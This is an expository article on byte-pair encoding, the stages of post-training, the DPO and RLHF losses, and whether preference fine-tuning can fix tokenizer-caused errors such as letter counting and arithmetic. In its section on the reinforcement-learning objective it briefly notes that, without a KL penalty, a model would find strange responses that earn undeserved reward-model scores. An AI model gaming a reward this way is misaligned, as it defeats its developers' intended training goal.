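# How tokenization choices shape what preference fine-tuning can and cannot correct

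## How tokenizers and preference training work

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, single character or short byte sequence from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the network receives it and joins the network's output tokens back into text. Developers normally build the tokenizer first, using statistics about which strings occur often. Preference fine-tuning comes much later, once the network can predict text in general, and trains it on judgements about which of two answers is better. Some errors in arithmetic, spelling, rare names and languages other than English trace back to how the tokenizer cuts text. Whether preference fine-tuning can remove them depends on how tokenization and preference fine-tuning each affect the model.

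### Building a vocabulary by merging

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a method for compressing files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. Translation systems of the time could typically hold only 30,000 to 50,000 distinct words and had trouble with any word outside that list. BPE starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair of symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The developer has to choose only the number of merges.

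The toy corpus in their code has four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The code also adds an end-of-word mark to each word, which this example omits. Each word starts as a sequence of single letters. The pairs e–s and s–t each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The pair w–e occurs eight times and l–o seven. When pairs tie, the code uses the one that came first in the corpus.

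| Merge | Count of the pair | The corpus afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| e + s → es | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| es + t → est | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| l + o → lo | 7 | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| lo + w → low | 7 | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

The vocabulary now has fourteen entries, made up of the ten original letters and four merged symbols. To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the same merges in the same order. For example, "lowest" does not occur in the corpus. The four merges turn its letters into l o w es t, then l o w est, then lo w est, and finally low est, so the word becomes two tokens, "low" and "est".

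The next three merges each join a pair that occurs six times, turning "newest" into a single token. The three after that join pairs that occur three times and do the same for "widest". After ten merges, "lower", which occurs only twice, is still split into low + e + r. Frequent words therefore become single tokens, while rare words are still in pieces when the developer stops merging. By this point, only five of the twenty vocabulary entries still occur in the encoded corpus, because fragments such as "wid" have been merged into longer tokens. Sennrich and colleagues noticed a real example, "safeguar", which appeared in their training text only as part of "safeguard".

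Modern tokenizers start from bytes, the 256 values computers use to store text, so the vocabulary covers any input. They usually attach the preceding space to a word. In the GPT-5 tokenizer, for example, entry 290 is " the" and entry 6602 is " token", according to Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026). Before merging, tokenizers split the text into words and other units, and merges cannot cross the boundaries between them.

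*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, describes how their tokenizer was trained in unusual detail. The developers learned a vocabulary of 256,000 entries from about 25.2 gigabytes of text, with 9.9 gigabytes of English, 5.9 of Arabic, 4.2 of code and structured text, and roughly 5 for sixteen other languages combined. A common English word therefore has far more chances to be merged into longer tokens than an equally common Malayalam word. The preliminary step also splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, regardless of merge counts. The developers tuned the mix by measuring how many tokens their sample texts needed. Their first tokenizer was less efficient on JSON and Python than those of other open models, so they gave both more weight.

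Vocabularies have grown since 2015. The tokenizer for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, o200k_harmony, has 201,088 entries (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) counts 248,044 in the public files of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. Vocabulary size alone is a poor predictor of how finely a tokenizer splits text. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) compares tokenizers across 100 natural languages and 20 programming languages. In that comparison, Google's Gemma 3, with about 262,000 entries, averages 4.30 bytes per token, hardly more than the 4.25 of gpt-oss. Kimi K2, with 164,000 entries, averages 3.19 because its makers devoted much of the vocabulary to Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

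BPE only counts pairs and takes no account of meaning or grammar, even when it splits "lowest" into "low" and "est". In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) object that BPE often doesn't match linguistic structure. They argue that developers should treat the tokenizer as a core modelling decision and design it together with the model.

### One text, many token sequences

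The fourteen-entry vocabulary can spell "lowest" with nine different token sequences, because the first half can be low, lo + w or l + o + w, and the second half can be est, es + t or e + s + t. Two such words in a row have 81 possible sequences, and ten have about 3.5 billion. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

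The tokenizer produces only one of these sequences, because it applies a fixed list of merges in a fixed order. This sequence is the canonical tokenization, and the others are non-canonical. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple test, which is to decode a sequence to text, encode that text again, and check whether the same sequence comes back. In the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the sequence tha + n + ks fails because "thanks" has its own token. The canonical tokenization may not be the one a person would guess. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into T + hing, although "Th" and "ing" are both in the vocabulary.

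A model whose training text has all passed through such a tokenizer never meets a non-canonical sequence. It still gives each of them some probability, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never outputs an exact zero. Strictly, then, the probability of a text is a sum over all its tokenizations:

$$P(\text{text}) = \sum_{s \,:\, \text{decode}(s) = \text{text}} p(s),$$

where *s* runs over token sequences and *p(s)* is the model's probability for one of them. In practice almost everyone computes only the canonical term. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) offers some justification: in its experiments the canonical sequence was the most likely one, and its probability came very close to the full sum.

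Researchers also use non-canonical sequences to study the effects of tokenization. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) randomly samples alternative splits from all token sequences that decode to a given string. Because the text stays identical, any change in the model's output must come from how it was split.

### From a token to a prediction

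The model represents each token as a number, its position in the vocabulary. This number selects one row of a large table, and that row is the token's input embedding, a list of learned values. The embedding does not explicitly include the token's spelling. Before training, the rows for "low" and "lowest" are no more related than those for any other two tokens, so the model must learn anything it encodes about a token's letters from training text.

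The input embeddings pass through the body of the network, a stack of layers that combines each position with the positions before it. At the last position the stack yields a vector *h*, the hidden state, which has to carry everything the model will use to choose the next token. A second table *W* then converts *h* into predictions. It has one row for each vocabulary entry, the token's output embedding, and the score of a token is the product of its row with *h*. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which is what the shorthand softmax(*Wh*) means:

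$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h)}{\sum_{u} \exp(w_u \cdot h)}.$$

Here *v* is the candidate token, *w_v* is its row in *W*, and the sum in the denominator runs over every token *u* in the vocabulary. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Raising one token's probability lowers the others'. The model samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

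In gpt-oss, the vocabulary has 201,088 entries and the hidden state has 2,880 components, so a table with one row per entry holds about 579 million parameters. The input and output tables together hold 1.16 billion, the figure OpenAI reports, which is about 1 percent of the parameters in the larger model and between 5 and 6 percent in the smaller. Some models save space by using one table for both purposes. The size of the layers in between does not depend on the size of the vocabulary. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) trained six small models with vocabularies from 8,192 to 262,144 entries. The layers between the tables had 37.7 million parameters in every model, and only the input and output tables grew.

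### The order of training

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. The model processes a huge collection of text, trillions of tokens for gpt-oss, and training adjusts all its parameters to raise the probability the model assigns to each actual next token. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?"

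Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a pretrained model into an assistant by training it on example answers to instructions. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's textbook on these methods, describes two changes. Developers wrap each message in special tokens that mark who is speaking, and they exclude the user's words from the loss so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions. SFT still trains the model token by token, treating one continuation as correct at each position.

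Preference fine-tuning works on whole responses. People or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the better one more likely and answers like the worse one less likely. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on the comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

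Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with a program. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of teaching slides, lists typical checks: computing the answer to a mathematics problem and comparing it with the model's, running a test suite on the model's code, and confirming that the model called the right tool with the right arguments. The reward is usually pass or fail.

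Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers can include refusals in the SFT examples, build preference pairs in which the refusal is the better answer, or reward refusals during reinforcement learning, so refusal training has no loss function of its own. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI applied it in the same post-training phase that taught reasoning and tool use.

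Real recipes vary, and the order above is partly a convention. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the changes. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and a short final run with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 placed a large run with verifiable rewards earlier in training, followed it with another round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, and finished with a mixture of verifiable and preference rewards. Several laboratories in 2026 train separate specialist models and then distil them into one, as with Kimi K3, which had nine specialist teachers.

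### The preference losses

Most reward models rest on an old statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Fitting the scores to a set of comparisons gives the following loss, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

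$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The prompt is *x*, the preferred response is *y_w* (for "win"), and the rejected response is *y_l* (for "lose"). 𝔼 is an average over the collection of comparisons, 𝒟. The reward model *r_φ*, with parameters *φ*, gives each response a single score. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If both responses score the same, the predicted probability of the observed preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

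An explicit reward model is normally a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that turns the hidden state at the last token into this number. It therefore uses the same tokenizer as the model it scores and starts with the same input embeddings.

In the reinforcement learning step the language model generates responses and training pushes up their expected reward, with a penalty for straying:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

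Here π_θ is the language model in training, with parameters *θ*, and π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability it gives to response *y* after prompt *x*. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, usually the SFT model. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over responses that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Developers want the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without the penalty the language model would soon find strange responses that get high scores they don't deserve. With verifiable rewards, the result of a programmatic check replaces *r_φ*, and the rest of the objective can stay the same.

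DPO begins from the same objective. For any reward function *r*, the best possible model has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(*r*/β) and rescales so that the total is one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this relation around, writing the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

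The rescaling factor *Z(x)* is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a score that compares the model in training with the reference model:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

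Putting this score where the Bradley-Terry loss had the reward model's gives a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The other symbols mean what they did before. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the difference inside σ rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. The score *s_θ* serves as an implicit reward model that one can compute from the language model's own probabilities.

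For a response from a stored dataset, π_θ(*y* | *x*) in practice means the probability of its canonical tokenization, because the tokenizer must encode the text before the model can score it. In reinforcement learning, the model scores the token sequence it has just sampled, which is usually also canonical, although the objective does not require it to be.

### What training leaves fixed

These procedures adjust only the network's parameters: the two embedding tables, the layers between them and, for an explicit reward model, the scoring layer. The list of merges belongs to a separate program that runs before the network, so no gradient (the signal used to update each parameter) reaches it. With the toy vocabulary above, the tokenizer would still split "lowest" into low + est after any amount of preference training.

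OpenAI states that it used the o200k_harmony tokenizer "across all training stages" of gpt-oss. This tokenizer differs slightly from the o200k tokenizer of earlier OpenAI models such as GPT-4o because OpenAI added entries for its chat format, including special tokens that mark the boundaries between messages. A developer who wants to split ordinary text differently has to change the tokenizer itself, and such changes tend to come with a new model version. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with an updated tokenizer in April 2026, it warned users that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before.

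## Which errors the tokenizer causes, and what correcting one requires

A tokenizer causes an error if splitting the same text differently, for the same task, would make the error disappear or become less frequent. A different split may remove only some of a model's mistakes on a task, so the tokenizer can be partly responsible for them.

Some errors come almost entirely from the tokenizer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the prompt "natural language processin". The model put a probability of only 0.002 on the letter "g". It had learned the phrase, since after "natural language" it gave the token " processing" a probability of 0.788. But because the tokenizer encodes " processing" as a single token, the model had also learned that "g" is unlikely to follow the tokens process + in. In Chinese, German and code, even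 prompts that end with a complete word or symbol can stop in the middle of a token. On such prompts, accuracy fell by 60 to 95 percent, even though the models only had to repeat a given sentence.

Other causes can produce similar wrong answers. The model may have met a fact too rarely in training, it may reason badly from information it has, or its raters may have preferred a wrong answer because they didn't know the right one. This is why researchers have disagreed about letter counting. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) concludes that the main problem is the counting itself and that tokenization plays no fundamental role. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that even a perfect counter would fail if it didn't know which letters each token contains.

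Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, found some support for both views across seven models. When the task was to count a given letter, accuracy fell as the true count rose (an average correlation of −0.31) and was almost unrelated to the number of tokens (−0.05). When GPT-4o had to give a letter's position, the best predictor of failure was the length of the token containing it. These correlations suggest, but don't prove, that weak counting explains more of the errors in the first task and the tokenizer more of those in the second. The number of tokens also seems to have little effect on errors in counting list items. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model did better on lists of random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although these took about four times as many tokens per item.

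The tokenizer's role is harder to determine when a model misspells a rare surname in a language with little training text, such as Malayalam. Because the name is rare, the tokenizer cuts it into many pieces, and the model has probably read it only a few times. A rater who doesn't know the family may also miss the mistake. A better split might help, but so might a hundred more training documents or a better-informed rater. Even if models did worse on names with more pieces, that wouldn't show that the splitting caused the errors, since rare names are both split into more pieces and seen less often in training.

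### Splitting the same text differently

The most direct test is to give a trained model the same text split into different tokens. Some earlier studies forced a new split by inserting characters into words. Uzan and Pinter object that this makes the input longer and unlike the model's training text. A non-canonical tokenization changes the split without adding characters.

Zheng and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model already trained to follow instructions. They built four tasks in which individual characters seemed likely to matter:

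- counting the most common letter in a word (1,001 questions)
- writing five words whose initials spell a random string (3,594)
- choosing the right description of a piece of code from four options (4,800)
- adding or subtracting ten-digit numbers (1,000)

For the first three, they split the prompt into single characters. For arithmetic, they grouped digits in threes from the right instead of the left, so that the groups lined up with thousands and millions. For example, they split 8492079913 into 8, 492, 079 and 913 instead of 849, 207, 991 and 3.

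| Task | Canonical split, % correct | Alternative split, % correct | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 66.5 | 73.5 | 21% |
| Acronyms | 49.7 | 57.4 | 15% |
| Describing code | 68.6 | 82.9 | 46% |
| Ten-digit arithmetic | 36.5 | 70.2 | 53% |

The model's parameters did not change, so it could already answer these extra questions, and the canonical split had been preventing it from doing so. By this measure, the tokenizer accounts for about half of the errors in arithmetic and code description, but a much smaller share of those in counting and acronyms.

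A gain suggests that the tokenizer caused the error, but a loss doesn't rule that out, because the new sequences are unfamiliar to the model and this can itself lower performance. Single-character prompts lowered the same model's score on CUTE, a benchmark that includes spelling and letter manipulation, from 68.0 to 52.7. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* suggests that this effect also varies between languages. A failure to improve on the Malayalam surname would therefore tell us little about whether the tokenizer was responsible.

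Almost any new split will correct some wrong answers by chance, so a good experiment needs random splits as a control. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found that splitting prompts at random let OLMo-2 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, solve some problems it had otherwise failed, though it hurt performance on easy ones. Zheng and colleagues report no such control for their four tasks. But random splits lowered the same model's scores on 18 of their 20 general benchmarks, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a gain of 33.7 points.

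Re-splitting the prompt also leaves the answer's tokens unchanged. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small models from scratch on three-digit addition and varied the split of the question and the answer separately. Models learned quickly and reliably when they wrote the answer digit by digit, but not when they had to produce it as one token. The split of the question made little difference to these learning curves. It mattered more at the best checkpoints, where models with single-token answers reached 98.9 percent accuracy when the question was split into digits and 85.3 percent when its numbers were kept whole. Still, some errors probably come from the output split, and a test that changes only the prompt would miss them.

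### Training models that differ only in their tokenizer

Training a separate model for each tokenizer removes the problem of unfamiliar sequences. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) does this for fourteen existing tokenizers. The models all have the same architecture, training data mix and number of training steps, with about a billion parameters outside the embedding tables. Any token that occurs in two vocabularies starts with the same embedding in both models.

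The researchers then wrote simple questions that most of the models could answer, such as completing "The capital of France is". Native speakers of five languages altered the questions in realistic ways that change the tokenization, for example with typos, missing accents or text typed on a foreign keyboard. The models lost between 17 and 27 percent of their original accuracy on average, depending on the tokenizer. The most robust tokenizer, TokenMonster, has a vocabulary of only 32,000 entries, built from English text alone. Increasing model size helped little, since models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokenizer lost 26, 26 and 22 percent.

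The tokenizer also affects scores on ordinary benchmarks. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same fourteen models and found a gap of 4.5 percentage points between the best and worst, averaged over five languages. On one benchmark the gap was 46 points.

The models differ in more than their tokenizers. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level tokenizer and 471 for Gemma 2's. To check whether this mattered, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text, and found that the difference in text did not explain the differences in robustness. The models also range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters because their embedding tables differ in size.

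Some of the differences come from how a tokenizer changes text before splitting it. The XGLM tokenizer converts decorative Unicode characters to plain ones, so the model receives different text. On text in those characters, the model with this tokenizer lost 11 percent of its accuracy, while the average loss was 53 percent. Under the definition above, this difference is an effect of the tokenizer program but not a tokenizer-caused error.

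Existing tokenizers differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences matter. *TokEval* (2026) trained its own tokenizers to vary design and training text deliberately. Lopardo and colleagues tested 27 published measures of tokenizer quality, including fragmentation, on 159 models, and none predicted performance reliably across languages and tasks. Knowing that a tokenizer splits a language into many pieces is therefore not enough to predict which errors will follow.

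### Comparing strings at the vocabulary cut-off

The surname was a hard case because rare strings are both fragmented and unfamiliar. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of an arbitrary threshold. BPE stops adding tokens when the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance, say 32,000. The next string it would have added is almost as common as the last one it did add, but stays in two pieces. If the model treats the two strings very differently, the split is the likely reason.

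The researchers ran BPE past the cut-off to learn which strings would have been added next. They then trained models with the shorter vocabulary and measured how much probability each model gave to the characters of strings near the cut-off, in a window of 5,000. In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for those outside, a difference of 2.88, or a factor of more than 17 in probability. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7.

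Lesci and colleagues prove that a perfect model would show no gap, but in the models they studied the gap slowly grew after an early drop in training. It was about as large at 850 million parameters as at 340 million. These are small models trained on English, and nobody has shown that the factor stays at 2.7 in a frontier model. The estimate is also an average for strings that narrowly missed a place in the vocabulary, so it may not apply to a surname split into eight pieces. And a low probability for a string doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. But the study does show that splitting a string lowers its probability, apart from any effect of rarity.

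### Four conditions for a correction

Preference training cannot change the split, so it has to correct these errors through the model's parameters. Four conditions seem necessary:

1. The model sometimes produces the right answer.
2. The reward signal tells right from wrong.
3. The update reaches the parameters responsible for the error.
4. The change carries over to cases that were not in the training data.

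They are premises to be tested, and each is open to an objection.

Reinforcement learning trains on responses sampled from the model, so it can reinforce a right answer only if the model samples one. If the right answer has a probability of 0.2 percent, sixteen samples will include it only about 3 percent of the time. When all sixteen fail a pass-or-fail check, the check gives no reason to prefer one over another. Once training does sample the right answer, the penalty for straying from the reference model need not prevent the correction. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a penalty weight β of 0.1, the optimal model under this objective would give the right answer about 98 percent of the time.

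With DPO, the model being trained doesn't have to produce the right answer itself, because a person or a stronger model can write it into the preference pairs. But *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that the loss doesn't explicitly push the model towards good responses that are missing from the comparisons, so the pairs have to include the answer. It is also hard to establish that a model never produces an answer. Jain and colleagues found programming problems that OLMo-2 solved only when they split the prompt into tokens differently.

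The need for an informative reward signal looks better supported. If raters can't tell the correct surname from a misspelling, their choices are random with respect to spelling. In the Bradley-Terry model, if raters pick the right answer with probability *q*, the learned score difference is log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). This is 0 when *q* is 0.5, about 0.4 when it is 0.6, and 2.2 when it is 0.9. Raters can therefore make many mistakes and still move the model in the right direction, as long as they do better than chance.

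Training can also improve things nobody grades. A rater who never checks a letter count may still prefer answers that spell the word out first, and those are probably right more often. Jain and colleagues also found that OLMo-2 got better at solving re-split programming problems during SFT and again during DPO, in step with its progress on normal prompts, though ordinary training does not involve grading how a prompt is split. These indirect gains fit a weaker version of the condition, in which the signal only has to favour right answers on average.

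The third condition is the easiest to doubt, because the model may be able to work around a faulty embedding. If a token's input embedding holds too little information about its letters, training that leaves the embedding unchanged cannot add any. But according to *One Byte, One Token* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has to break a word apart in its "thinking" before it can work on the letters. Once it has written the letters out, each can be a separate token that later steps can use directly. Preference training could encourage the model to do this without changing the original embedding, provided the model can already spell the word. The update then has to reach only parameters that can work around the fault, which is a much weaker requirement.

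Some errors may be better corrected by changing how the model samples than by changing its parameters. Xu and colleagues found that prompts ending in the middle of a token hurt larger models at least as much as smaller ones. A sampling method that considers every token sequence compatible with the prompt raised accuracy on the repetition task to 100 percent without any training.

Generalizing to new cases matters because a model that has only memorized the number of r's in "strawberry" has not learned to count letters. Memorization may be enough for a developer who only cares about a short list of product names. For spelling, a developer could in principle train on the letters of every entry in the finite vocabulary, but the model would still have to combine them correctly in new words. Training on every case is impractical for arithmetic, since there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit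 numbers, and no list of surnames is ever complete.

### The missing experiment

The obvious way to test these conditions is to take models that differ only in their tokenizer, fine-tune them on the same preference pairs, and compare the remaining errors. No published study appears to have done this. Altıntaş and colleagues tested base models and left instruction-following to future work. Baeumel and colleagues say their experiment does not cover how output tokens interact with preference optimization.

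A few projects come close to this experiment. *Bolmo* (2025) converted an existing model to bytes, then used task arithmetic to transfer earlier post-training to it, which avoided the preference training that the experiment would need to repeat. Task arithmetic adds the difference between two sets of parameters to a third. *CTPD* (2026) presents a method for passing preferences between models with different tokenizers, but it does not aim to compare the tokenizers. Jain and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues follow models through stages of post-training without changing the tokenizer. For now, evidence about what the tokenizer's split causes and evidence about what preference training changes come from separate experiments.

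## Which parameters preference training moves

Without an experiment that varies only the tokenizer, the gradient of the DPO loss is a good place to start. It shows which parameters a preference pair changes and in which direction. These changes depend heavily on which tokens the two responses share.

### The gradient of a preference pair

For a prompt *x* with preferred response *y_w* and rejected response *y_l*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write the gradient of the DPO loss as

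$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, c\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big], \qquad c = \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l) - s_\theta(x,y_w)\big).$$

Training moves the parameters a small step against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor *c* starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the model learns to separate the pair. The frozen reference model affects only *c*, so it changes the size of the step but not its direction.

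The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each gradient in the brackets is also a sum over tokens. At position *t* the model has a hidden state *h_t* and gives each vocabulary entry *u* a probability *p_t(u)*. Differentiating the softmax formula with respect to *w_u*, the output embedding of *u*, gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\partial w_u} = \big(\mathbb{1}[u = y_t] - p_t(u)\big)\,h_t,$$

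where 𝟙[*u* = *y_t*] is 1 if *u* is the token actually in the response and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the rejected response's terms from the preferred one's leaves a different result at each stage of the response:

| Position | What the two responses share | Net push on the output embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first difference | Token and context | None |
| At the first difference | Context only | Up for the preferred token, down for the rejected one |
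| After the first difference | Perhaps tokens, but not context | Possibly some on every row |

Before the first difference, the model computes the same hidden state and the same probabilities for both responses, so the terms cancel exactly (as long as the network does not randomly switch units off during training). At the first difference, suppose the preferred response has token *a* and the rejected one token *b*. The hidden state *h* is still the same, the *p(u)* terms cancel, and with learning rate η the update is

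$$\Delta w_a = \eta\beta c\,h, \qquad \Delta w_b = -\eta\beta c\,h.$$

If there is only one prompt and both responses consist of a single token, preference training changes only those two tokens' rows in the output table. SFT on token *a* would instead push down the row of every other token in proportion to its current probability.

*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out a drawback of the cancellation. If the model assigns low probability to a token that both responses contain before they diverge, DPO does not directly train it to raise that probability.

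### The strawberry example

Suppose a user asks how many r's there are in "strawberry". The preferred response is "strawberry has 3 r's", the rejected one is "strawberry has 2 r's", and the tokenizer gives the digit its own token. The terms for "strawberry has" cancel, so the first update changes the output matrix rows for "3" and "2".

Suppose the model gives "2" a probability of 60 percent, "3" 30 percent and everything else 10 percent. An update that adds 0.5 to the score of "3", the right answer, and subtracts 0.5 from the score of "2" changes these probabilities to about 38, 52 and 10 percent, so "3" becomes the most likely answer.

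Both responses end in "r's", but after different digits, so the terms from "r's" need not cancel. They are probably small, because a model that has written "strawberry has 3" in reply to this question already gives "r's" nearly all the probability for what comes next, so the factor 𝟙[*u* = *y_t*] − *p_t(u)* is close to zero for every row. The digit therefore gets the first push and also the strongest.

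Yuan and colleagues analyse pairs like this, whose responses differ by one token in the middle. They treat the scores at each position as separate trainable numbers and assume that the shared ending is more likely after the preferred token than after the rejected one. Under these assumptions, one training step leaves the beginning unchanged, makes the preferred token more likely, and makes each token of the shared ending slightly less likely. They also trained GPT-2 small on sentiment labels. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred one became more likely. When both continued with "sentiment", or with "sentiment based on my judgement", the preferred response as a whole became less likely, and the drop was larger with the longer ending. Similarly, the sentence "strawberry has 3 r's" could become less likely while "3" becomes more likely, though for a counting question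 the digit matters more.

Neither response makes the model predict the letters of "strawberry" in order, so the pair doesn't directly train what the model knows about them. It can affect that knowledge indirectly, because the gradient also passes back through the hidden state *h* into the earlier layers and the word's input embeddings. Training pushes *h* in the direction *w*₃ − *w*₂, the difference between the two output embeddings. Any change that moves *h* that way lowers the loss, including one that only links the word "strawberry" to the digit 3.

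Such a change can make answers about other words worse. "Blueberry" has two r's. If the inner product of the hidden state before its digit and the strawberry state is 90 percent of the strawberry state's squared length, the update to the output rows also adds 0.45 to the score of "3" for blueberry and subtracts 0.45 from the score of "2". Preference pairs about blueberry would counteract this. The derivation doesn't rule out that, with enough different words, the easiest way to fit all the pairs is to use the letters.

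### Tokens that never appear in the data

In the input table, by contrast, a token's row gets a gradient of exactly zero if the token appears in neither the prompts nor the responses. The model never looks up that row, so the row has no effect on the loss. Some optimizers also shrink all parameters slightly at every step, which can change the row but adds no information about the token.

Although the loss does not score the prompt, the model's predictions depend on it, so a token that appears only in the prompt can still get a gradient through its input embedding. In the strawberry example, the input embeddings of the shared words can also change, even though the terms for predicting those words cancel.

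A token's absence from the preference data has a weaker effect on the output table than on the input table. Once the chosen and rejected responses differ, the *p(u)* terms in the gradient reach every output row, but they are tiny for tokens the model almost never predicts. If the model uses one table for input and output, any update to an output row also changes that token's input embedding. These effects matter most for tokens that were also under-trained in pretraining, which researchers can often detect from their embeddings.

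An unchanged embedding does not mean unchanged behaviour, because all tokens pass through the same layers. For a small step, the change in the log-probability of any other response *z* to any other prompt *x′* is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(z\mid x') \approx \eta\beta c\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z\mid x'),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\rangle.$$

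The angle brackets denote an inner product over all parameters, most of which are in the layers between the two tables. A model trained to answer politely can stay polite when a prompt contains a surname that didn't appear in any preference pair, if its layers process that surname much as they process familiar ones.

### Implicit reward models and unseen wording

How far a preference carries over to different tokens also depends on how the model turns its hidden states into a reward. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit reward models with implicit ones like those DPO trains. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss.

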